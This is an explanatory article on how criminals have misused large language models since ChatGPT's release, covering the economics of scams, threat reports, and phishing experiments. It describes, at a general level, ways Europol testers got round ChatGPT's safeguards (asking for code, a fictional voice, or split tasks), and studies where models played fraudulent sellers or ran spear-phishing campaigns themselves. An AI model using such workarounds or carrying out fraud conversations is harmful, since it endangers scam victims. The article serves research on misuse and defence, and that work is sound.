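# Misuse of Large Language Models after ChatGPT and Its Effect on Safety Research

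## How ChatGPT put language models into everyday use

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and can then write, translate, converse and produce computer code on request. Until late 2022, most people who worked with LLMs were researchers and software developers. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released ChatGPT, a free web page for chatting with an LLM. Within four years, more than a billion people were using OpenAI's products every week. Some of those people want to defraud, deceive or hack others. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to harm other people, as opposed to harm that comes from the system's own errors or aims.

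### From predicting words to following instructions

An LLM is first trained only to predict the next word in a passage. Each prediction is compared with the word that actually follows, and the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, are adjusted to make the right word a little more likely next time. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Predicting text well takes some grasp of grammar, facts and style, and GPT-2 could do rudimentary translation and summarising although nobody had trained it for either.

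A model in this raw state is awkward to use. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, but also by more questions or an advertisement, and a program that only continues text may produce any of these. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the remedy that OpenAI adopted. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses to users' requests, and trained GPT-3, the successor of GPT-2, to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same request from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, the language model generated responses to about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers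 call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The result was InstructGPT, and the contractors preferred its output to that of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should add nothing to the source, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the request asked for respectful language, but it did no better on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

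ChatGPT applied the same method to conversation. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. The announcement compares ChatGPT with InstructGPT on a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then answered as if he had come.

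A chat product also adds other software around the model. This software gives the model the earlier messages, so a user can correct a reply or ask for another version. Dejan's *ChatGPT*, a marketing firm's short history of the product, notes that it also adds hidden instructions from the provider. ChatGPT had a filter from the start that warned about or blocked certain kinds of unsafe content. Such a filter is a classifier, a separate model that labels a request or reply as harmful or harmless.

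### An earlier alarm over GPT-2

Worry about misuse predates ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it declined to release the full model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing, in which messages pose as a trusted sender to obtain credentials, money or access. The company at first published only a small version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and intended it to give people time to study each size before the next one appeared.

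The studies gave some grounds for concern. In August OpenAI reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had selected the machine-written samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need to catch 99.9% or more. But when OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no malicious code, instructions for misuse or actual cases, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

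The record gives only weak support to the view that concern about GPT-2 was a false alarm, or to the view that caution worked. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it could at best delay others' access. The model was also a poor tool for criminals, because it needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI expected the risk to rise once such models became more reliable and coherent, and RLHF later more or less made them so.

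### What changed on 30 November 2022

ChatGPT's model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and developers had been sending requests to GPT-3 since before then. ChatGPT opened this kind of model to more people because the preview was free and users could say what they wanted, in any of many languages, without writing code or knowing how to phrase prompts. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its filter would block some safe content and allow some unsafe content. Three years earlier, the company had held back a far weaker model for nine months, but it released ChatGPT with a plan to learn from users' reports and fix faults as they appeared, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

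By the usual estimate, which Dejan repeats, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. OpenAI's own announcements give firmer figures. At the company's developer conference in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said weekly users had grown from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million, according to Willison's (2025) *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. Much of that growth came in 2025. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million for the end of March and 700 million for August. The count was 900 million in February 2026, and Faisal's (2026) *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* puts it at about 1.2 billion in early December.

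These are the company's own figures, but an outside estimate is at least compatible with them. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reports that the market researcher Sensor Tower put the ChatGPT app at one billion monthly users in May 2026. A monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses, so it should be somewhat higher. None of these figures includes people who use only the products of Google, Anthropic, Meta or the Chinese laboratories.

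Businesses followed, and in February 2026 OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land. It had more than two million business customers by the end of July, CTV News reported, and 2.5 million in September, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own site. The number of customers is weak evidence of how much their staff rely on the product.

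ChatGPT use has grown fastest, in relative terms, outside the rich countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports the fastest growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and says that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied conversations from four countries and classed most of them as personal: 55% in Nigeria and Pakistan, 62% in India and 64% in Brazil. Writing was the largest category of work conversations in all four countries, at 28% to 42%.

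If only one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users had criminal intentions, that would still be some 120,000 people. Ordinary use also offers them good cover. A fraudster who asks for a polite letter about an overdue invoice is making the same request as millions of honest users, and the text of the request may contain nothing to tell them apart.

### Chat, API and downloadable weights

How well a provider can detect and stop misuse depends on how people access the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Three of them matter most in practice.

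The provider of a chat product runs the model on its own servers, and users can do little more than type and read. The provider can quickly change its filters or close an account. An API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the provider's model, gives customers more freedom. Their programs can send thousands of requests, and sometimes customers can also train the model further on their own examples. The provider can still log activity, look for risky behaviour and limit the number of requests. But a company that builds an app on an API may have many users, and the provider often knows little about them.

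The third form is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Solaiman notes that misuse of such models is hard to track and that users can more easily weaken or disable the safety controls. Restricting downloads to approved people does not help much, because any of them can pass on a copy. In 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering access on hosted servers. Large models need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them. Openness also has benefits, because outsiders can study an open model properly and power over the technology is not concentrated in a few rich companies. But the provider cannot recall a downloaded copy, and criminals have since built their own chat services on models that no provider controls.

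### The first warnings

Reports of criminal interest in ChatGPT appeared within weeks of its launch. *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January by the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point, described three cases from underground hacking forums.

In the first, a forum member shared a program, written with ChatGPT, that searched a computer for 12 common file types, copied and compressed the files, and sent them unencrypted to a server. In another thread, a member known as USDoD posted a script for encrypting files, said it was the first he had written, and confirmed that OpenAI's tool had helped him finish it. If its errors were fixed, the script could have been used as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the third, a member posted about building a marketplace for illegal goods and included code that looked up current cryptocurrency prices.

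Check Point observed forum posts and some working or half-working code. It reported no victims or attacks, and it relied largely on the posters' own accounts of how they had used ChatGPT. Its analysts called the tools "pretty basic" and thought it too early to tell whether criminals would adopt ChatGPT. They also wrote that many of the criminals using it had no programming skill. That may be right, but a few threads are limited evidence for it, and Check Point itself described the author of the file stealer as technically able. Later that month, *I, Chatbot* (2023), from the security company Recorded Future, rated criminals a more immediate threat than states.

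The best-known early warning came from Europol, the European Union's police agency, on 27 March. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) describes workshops in which the agency's specialists in fields such as cybercrime and counterterrorism tested criminal uses of ChatGPT. They could get round many of its safeguards fairly easily, for example by asking for the answer as code or in the voice of a fictional character, or by breaking a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, Europol checked again, and every use it had identified still worked. Its experts singled out phishing, because criminals with basic English could now write messages without the mistakes that used to give such emails away.

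The workshops tested what the model would do for police officers. They did not measure what criminals were doing with it, and the public version of the paper contains no crime figures. Europol stated that malicious actors had already used ChatGPT to create malware, but its supporting example was a Check Point article of December 2022, in which the company's own researchers had staged an attack to show that it was possible. Europol also acknowledged that everything ChatGPT told its experts was freely available online. The case for concern therefore rested on uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with the model than with existing tools. Europol's specialists judged that the model made crime significantly easier to learn, but they did not compare it with a search engine. By 2026 Europol was more definite. In the subtitle of *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its yearly assessment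 of online crime, it named AI among the things that "are expanding cybercrime".

### Misuse and misalignment

All these warnings concern misuse, where the model does what its user wants, such as writing a phishing email, and the user is at fault. In misalignment, by contrast, the system does something its developers and users did not intend, as when InstructGPT made up facts in a summary. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

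Solutions to the two problems can conflict, because a perfectly obedient model would also help a fraudster. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model to be helpful to its user, honest, and harmless to people in general, but a request for a phishing email puts helpfulness in conflict with harmlessness. Developers resolve this conflict through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This training can use the same human rankings that teach the model to follow instructions, so the same technique serves both alignment research and misuse prevention.

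In other areas, preventing misuse and aligning models overlap little. Closing a fraudster's account does not make a model more truthful, and a model that never deceived its developers could still write convincing spam. Security is a separate concern that includes protecting a model's weights from theft, which matters however well the model behaves. Safety research covers all of this, along with tests for dangerous abilities. When a laboratory promises to spend more on "safety", the money may go to alignment research or to a larger team for banning accounts. A wave of fraud is a much more obvious reason to expand that team than to fund alignment research.

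## How cheap text and conversation change the costs of abuse

Whether language models can cause a wave of fraud depends largely on what fraud costs. A fraudster who writes to strangers has to pay for sending the messages, for the hours spent talking to people who answer, and for collecting the money. A language model makes the conversations much cheaper but lowers the other two costs far less.

### A simple model of a mass scam

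Suppose a scammer sends N messages at a cost of c each. A share r of the recipients reply. Each reply costs h in labour, because someone has to answer questions, calm doubts and explain how to pay. A share q of the repliers end up paying an amount V. Then

profit = N(r·q·V − r·h − c)

Inside the brackets are the average income per message, the average labour cost per message and the cost of sending it.

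In a hypothetical scam, sending 100,000 messages at half a cent each costs $500. If 0.5% of recipients reply, the scammer has 500 conversations, which cost $4,000 at $8 each. If 1% of those who reply pay $1,000 each, the five payments bring in $5,000 and leave a profit of $500.

A language model could take over this scammer's conversations, which would cut the cost of each reply from $8 to 20 cents. Or it could personalise the opening messages, which would triple the reply rate but add 3 cents to the cost of each message.

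| Campaign (invented figures) | Replies | Income | Cost of conversation | Cost of sending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message, human labour | 500 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Standard message, automated conversation | 500 | $5,000 | $100 | $500 | $4,400 |
| Personalised message, human labour | 1,500 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $3,500 | −$500 |
| Personalised message, automated conversation | 1,500 | $15,000 | $300 | $3,500 | $11,200 |

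Better text alone turns a small profit into a loss. Personalised messages cost $3,000 more to send and bring in 1,000 extra replies, but an average reply earns $10 and costs $8 to handle, so those replies are worth only $2,000. If a model handles each conversation for 20 cents, the same replies are worth $9,800. Early warnings about ChatGPT, including Europol's, focused on well-written phishing emails. Cheap conversation matters as much, and in this example the better emails are worth paying for only because of it. The example assumes that a model persuades people as well as a human scammer does, and that the extra people who reply are as likely to pay as the others.

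The security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023) that the work of persuading people who replied, rather than the number of replies, limited human-run scams. They expected language models to remove that work.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) gives a rough measurement of what that work costs. It had ten widely available models play a seller who gives away patio furniture and wants a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. The same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the seller's third turn, and all the conversations together cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. The payment rate is little guide to how human victims would respond, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture. The cost per conversation is far below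 the 20 cents in the example, although a scam that takes weeks would need much longer exchanges. Romance scams of that kind still rely mostly on people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that they depend heavily on coerced workers who follow scripts, and its investigators received no reports of a scam that models ran from beginning to end.

### Why scam emails were so implausible

An older argument about human scammers shows what else changes when conversation takes little labor. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines why fraudsters kept telling a story that most people already knew as a joke. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and 34% named another West African country. The scammers were already inventing stolen millions, corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes, so they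 could surely have named a different country.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, suggested that the implausible story saves labour. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply can lead to hours of work. The scammer loses most on people who correspond with him at length and then realise it is a scam. An absurd email puts these people off at the start, so those who still answer are unusually gullible. A more sensible email would attract more replies and more victims, but it would make less profit.

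The reasoning rests on a simple inequality. Let d be the share of targets who would pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of trying someone who does not pay. Approaching everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of targets would pay, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. When the share who would pay is too low for that, the scammer must pick his targets, and he gives up on many people who would have paid because he cannot tell them from the rest. The number of victims therefore falls much faster than the number of people who would pay. In one of Herley's calculations, a tenfold fall in the share of targets who would pay cut the number of victims about a thousandfold.

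In the scam model, a failed conversation costs h and a successful one earns V − h, so the inequality becomes q > h/V. If a conversation costs $8 and a victim pays $1,000, at least one replier in 125 has to pay, even before the cost of sending. If a conversation costs 20 cents, one in 5,000 is enough. Suppose that a more plausible email raises the reply rate from 0.5% to 2%, but only 0.4% of these repliers pay. The scammer has 2,000 conversations and receives eight payments. He loses $8,500 with human labour but makes $7,100 with automated conversation, compared with $4,400 from the implausible email. Automation removes his reason to screen people out, so it becomes worth pursuing people who would have dismissed a Nigerian prince email but might believe a subtler story. Schneier and Raghavan predicted this wider pool of victims in 2023.

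Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian emails might be the work of beginners who lacked the means to do better and rarely earned anything, while a small number of more careful scammers made most of the money. This is a fair objection to his account of why the emails looked as they did, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, since anyone who spends time or money on each conversation has to care who replies.

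Herley also saw a possible defence in his argument. People who pose as victims and waste the scammer's time lower the share of conversations that pay. Hobbyists called scambaiters have done this for years, and language models can now do it too. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) modelled a contest between automated baiters and automated scammers, in which the scammer keeps updating his estimate of whether the other party is real. Under their main assumptions, his average profit turned negative once the share of baiters among his targets reached somewhere between 55% and 60%, so fake victims would have to outnumber real ones. They also assumed that each turn with a baiter costs the scammer a twentieth of a successful payment, which is vastly more than Squire's models cost to run. If conversation were cheaper, the necessary share of baiters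 would presumably be higher still. Baiters probably do more damage by getting the scammer to reveal the bank account he wants the money paid into, which the bank can then close.

### Delivery, attention and moving the money

A language model cannot produce several things that fraud depends on, including bank accounts. There is a serious argument that these, rather than text or conversation, have always been the real limits on fraud.

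The need to deliver messages limits how much a scammer gains from cheap text and conversation. In the model, spam filters and account bans lower r, because fewer people see the messages, and raise c, because the scammer has to keep buying new accounts. If a filter stops nine messages in ten, the standard campaign gets 50 replies and an average of half a payment, so it loses $10 even with automated conversation. Real reply rates can be far lower than the invented ones. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* reports a campaign in which almost 350 million emails led to 28 sales, an income of less than a thousandth of a cent per message. For such a campaign, the cost of writing or conversation hardly matters compared with the cost of delivery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes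 a similar point about propaganda, which often costs more to get in front of people than to produce.

Victims' attention is also scarce, which limits both r and q. People can answer only so many strangers, and when every scammer has the same tools, they compete for the same people, who learn to be more suspicious. Members of underground forums have noticed the competition, and human conversation can apparently now sell at a premium. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) quotes one member advising someone who sells sexual chats under a female persona to stress that she is real and charge more, because "everything is agencies and chatbots".

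The strongest evidence for a bottleneck concerns moving the money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, examined why criminals offered stolen bank logins for a few cents per dollar in the account. A bank can reverse a fraudulent online transfer, so a thief with a password needs a money mule, someone who receives the money in their own account and forwards it by an irreversible route. Mules are hard to recruit, and most handle a single transfer before the bank steps in. Florêncio and Herley cited a Cisco estimate that stolen logins might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. Legal-looking businesses faced a similar constraint. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and Enright (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that spammers advertised.

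In the model, this bottleneck caps N·r·q, the number of payments. Suppose the scammer's mules can handle only five payments. The personalised and automated campaign still persuades 15 people, but it collects $5,000 instead of $15,000, and its profit drops from $11,200 to $1,200. The standard message with automated conversation would make a profit of $4,400. So a shortage of mules removes most of the benefit of finding more victims, but the scammer still saves on labour.

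This limit is tighter for some types of fraud than for others. Florêncio and Herley wrote about thieves who empty American consumers' accounts without permission, and expressly limited their conclusions to that setting. In a scam that works by conversation, the victim usually makes the payment, and banks are much less willing to refund it. A US Senate investigation cited by Satyam and colleagues found that in 2023 the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed 12% of claims from customers whom a scammer had talked into paying, compared with 38% of claims for unauthorised fraud. Such scammers still rely on mules or cryptocurrency, but reversals are less of a risk for them. The people who organise these services may matter more than the software. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the underground forum Dread, found that a small group of users connected the stages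 of the fraud business, from developing tools to extracting money, and that generative AI had so far spread through this group without changing the structure of the business.

### Uplift depends on the alternative

A criminal who uses a language model might have committed the same crime without it. The model should therefore be judged by its uplift, the extra harm it makes possible. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with what would have happened if the criminal had not had the model.

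In the example, automated conversation raises profit by $3,900 for a scammer who would otherwise pay $8 per reply. Another scammer might already have workers who cost only $2 per reply. He earns $3,500 without the model and $4,400 with it, so the same use of the model raises his profit by only $900. By this reasoning, a compound full of forced workers may gain less per conversation than a lone fraudster who could not have hired anyone.

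A criminal's alternative to a given model may also be another model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that sets its danger thresholds at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". This test is sensible for a single release, but it can miss the effect of a series of releases. If criminals can already download a model that is nearly as good, a provider can truthfully report low uplift for each new model as general capability keeps rising, even though the whole series may add a lot.

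Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean help with harmful tasks for people with bad intentions, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. A figure for uplift is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it describes.

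The harm from abuse can also be much larger than the criminal's profit. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. A model that made spam slightly more profitable could do a lot of damage to people who never buy anything.

### Threat reports, experiments and victim statistics

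Evidence about the misuse of language models comes mainly from three places, and each has its own bias.

A threat report is a provider's published account of misuse it found and the accounts it banned. Such reports are valuable because they describe real criminals. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* quotes OpenAI's account of a network in Cambodia whose operators used ChatGPT. Some built trust through dating personas and then introduced fraudulent investments in cryptocurrency or gold, while others posed as police officers and demanded fines. But a provider sees only its own users and reports only on those it catches, so careful criminals and those who run downloaded models are missing. The provider also chooses which cases to publish and has an interest in showing that its detection works. It can read what a scammer typed but usually cannot trace the victim's money,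 let alone find out what the scammer would have earned with a hired writer. Threat reports can therefore establish that a kind of misuse exists, but they are close to useless for estimating how common it is.

Researchers can measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists many ways these experiments can go wrong. People assigned to work without the model may use AI anyway, which hides part of the effect. The provider may update the model partway through, or the scoring may reward fluent text instead of success at the real task. Volunteers given a short artificial task may behave differently from professionals who have weeks to spend. Fraud experiments are also limited because researchers cannot steal from people, and simulated victims may be too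 easy to persuade.

The choice of task matters just as much. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute questioned models over many successive prompts about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Without advanced techniques for bypassing safeguards, the testers obtained only limited useful information. Eight of Squire's ten models played the fraudulent seller in almost every conversation after a plain instruction. These results are compatible because Mai and colleagues tested what a human scammer could learn from a model, while Squire tested whether the model would carry out the conversation itself. An experienced scammer needs labour more than advice, so a test of advice can miss a large fall in h.

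Victim statistics record actual losses, but most victims never complain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. According to Satyam and colleagues, American consumers reported $12 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission for 2024, but the commission thought the true figure could be as high as $195.9 billion.

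Attributing losses to AI is harder still. Victims can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages, so the roughly 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI in 2025 may omit many cases and include some where the victim guessed wrong. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) used Reddit data to study scam text messages and found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that depend on a reply. The timing fits a fall in the cost of conversation after ChatGPT's release, but growth in the scam industry for other reasons, or a greater readiness to post about scams, could have produced the same rise.

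The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly cautious about AI-generated content in fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse. It finds that serious cases are well documented, including executives who transferred millions to impostors, but that systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are remain limited. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and incident databases, and many victims and companies are too embarrassed to come forward. Recorded incidents involving AI-generated content in a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have risen considerably since 2021, though greater press interest can raise that count as well as more crime.

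## Spam and phishing email

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected since February 2022. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least about 51% of the spam in this collection and 14% of the business email compromise, a fraud in which someone posing as an executive or supplier asks staff to make a payment. They intended both figures as minimums.

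### Using ChatGPT's release date to find machine-written email

Nothing in an email reliably shows whether a person or a machine wrote it, and programs that try to detect machine-written text make mistakes. The researchers assumed that people had written practically every email sent before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so they counted the share of these emails that a detector flagged as machine-written as its false-alarm rate. They also had language models write a varied set of emails to measure how much machine-written text each detector missed. They then ran three detectors on the emails sent after the release.

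Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a detector flags 1% of emails from before ChatGPT and 40% of those from a later month. False alarms would account for only about one percentage point of the 40, so a language model must have written most of the flagged emails. The true share of model-written emails may be higher, because the detector also misses some. All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers based their estimates on the most precise one.

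Developers could use GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out, so a few of the older emails may have been machine-written. That would make the detectors look worse than they are and push the estimate down. If people have since started to write more like chatbots, the estimate would be too high. The choice of emails is probably a bigger limitation, because the collection leaves out emails that Barracuda failed to detect, and most of the recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken.

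The senders used the models mainly to polish their writing. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but put no more time pressure on the reader. Some spam emails were rewordings of a single message. Barracuda thinks the senders were testing which version got past filters and attracted more clicks, as advertisers do, but the emails alone don't prove this. Hao similarly told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

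The share of spam written by machines is a poor measure of harm. A spammer who has ChatGPT rewrite an old template and sends it to the same addresses raises that share even if he gains no additional victims. Most spam earns almost nothing. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who co-led the study, told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that the 51% was no cause for worry as long as the spam remained plain text.

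The 14% figure for business email compromise may matter more, because this kind of attack has the highest median loss in the FBI complaint data cited in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026). Targeted email in general does damage out of proportion to its volume. Barracuda estimated in 2023 that spear phishing, which tailors each message to its recipient, made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but played a part in 66% of data breaches. Tailoring used to take a person's time, which kept it rare. If a model can tailor messages to thousands of people at once, that could change the harm from phishing much more than better grammar does.

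### An experiment on 7,700 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, technicians and administrators. None had volunteered. The research team made the experiment part of the university's compulsory training, in which staff receive harmless phishing emails. The team collected staff addresses from public sources, as a criminal would, and searched the web for each address. They found information about 4,010 people and nothing about the other 3,731.

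Small open-weight models running on the researchers' own computers then profiled each person from the search results and used the profile to write an email from an invented academic contact, for example about a conference or joint project. The researchers sent these emails to 3,310 people. For another 100 randomly chosen people, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did this by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

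Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset notice written by a person or a staff-survey invitation written by GPT-4o. These recipients included everyone without public information and 600 people with it, whom the researchers had set aside for comparison. Anyone who clicked on a link reached a page that explained the exercise and gave advice on recognising phishing.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
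|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

These rates are shares of delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the models' personalised emails because they calculated that rate as a share of emails sent.

They conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this overstates its effect. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without public information, who may use their work email less. Among people with public information, 5.9% of delivered generic emails (32 of 547) led to a click. The models' personalised emails were clicked at about 1.8 times that rate, and the difference is still too large to put down to chance. Some of it may come from the subject of the emails,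 since even an impersonal conference invitation may interest academics more than a password notice.

The models took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, roughly a ninth of the time the human expert needed. Czybik and colleagues estimated the cost of 4,010 emails at $120, or 3 cents each, most of it for computing. The estimate covers searching and writing, but not building the system.

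Several features of the experiment probably kept the click rates low. The staff had regular training, and a week before the first phishing email they received a warning and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The models were also weaker than the commercial ones available at the time. The university exempted the emails from its spam filter, which could have raised the click rates, but this may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. But when criminals reuse the same senders and web domains, filters can recognise those even if the text looks innocent.

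The experiment also covered only one university, and the researchers did not try to find out how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to enter a password.

The study was ethically awkward because participants had not individually consented and could not withdraw. The staff council had approved the compulsory training on the condition that clicks stayed anonymous, so that the university could not punish anyone for a mistake. This anonymity also meant that the researchers could not identify and remove one person's data. Data protection officers at both institutions approved the plan. The researchers checked every personalised email and removed four with unsuitable content. They have not published their code.

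### When personal details help

More information about a person did not make the models' personalised emails more effective. The emails had click rates of 12.7% among people with short profiles, 12.1% among those with medium-length profiles and 6.3% among those with long profiles. Personalisation made little difference in the last group, where generic emails had a click rate of 5.5%.

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased the long profiles too freely and lost the details that make an email convincing. Their measurements support this only slightly, since a typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are senior academics who receive dubious conference invitations every week, which may make them more suspicious of such emails.

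In a survey published in September 2026, Francia and colleagues asked 180 American workers about their job, a colleague and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each worker, using four different amounts of this information. When an email mentioned only the workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. This rose to about 36% when the model was also given their name and job title, and adding their responsibilities made no difference. It reached 43.0% when the model was also given details of the colleague and the project.

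Participants often said that an email was convincing because it matched their daily work, but wrong details made emails less convincing. One participant, who never wrote lesson plans, was suspicious of an email that mentioned them. Among responses other than opening the link, the share who would report the email as phishing fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest, and more people said they would just delete it. This helps attackers, because a security team that receives no reports cannot warn other staff.

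These percentages measure stated intentions, so they are weak evidence of how many people would click in practice. The participants knew every email was simulated phishing. They had also supplied the personal information themselves, so it was more accurate than what a criminal would usually find online.

### Why a smaller study found much higher click rates

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than half of the people who received an AI-written phishing email clicked on the link. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each $5, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system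 researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when people checked and corrected the AI system's work.

The participants in the two experiments were in very different situations. Heiding and colleagues told theirs to expect targeted marketing emails, whereas the staff in Braunschweig had just received a warning about phishing. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in which field, which made it easy to find the right person online. Someone who has just signed up for a study is also likely to be reading their email, while a list of staff addresses includes people on holiday and accounts that nobody checks. Even the control email did three times as well as the generic emails in Braunschweig, so much of the gap has nothing to do with AI. Better models probably account for some of the rest, since Heiding and colleagues used commercial models, mainly GPT-4o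 for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing.

The studies also disagree about whether models can match people. Heiding and colleagues found no difference, while the human expert in Braunschweig did more than twice as well as the models. However, the experts did different work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the smaller study, reports that its experts wrote one email for a group of about 25 people. The expert in Braunschweig wrote a separate email for each person. With groups of 25, a click rate of 54% also has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the AI system could have been considerably better or worse than the experts.

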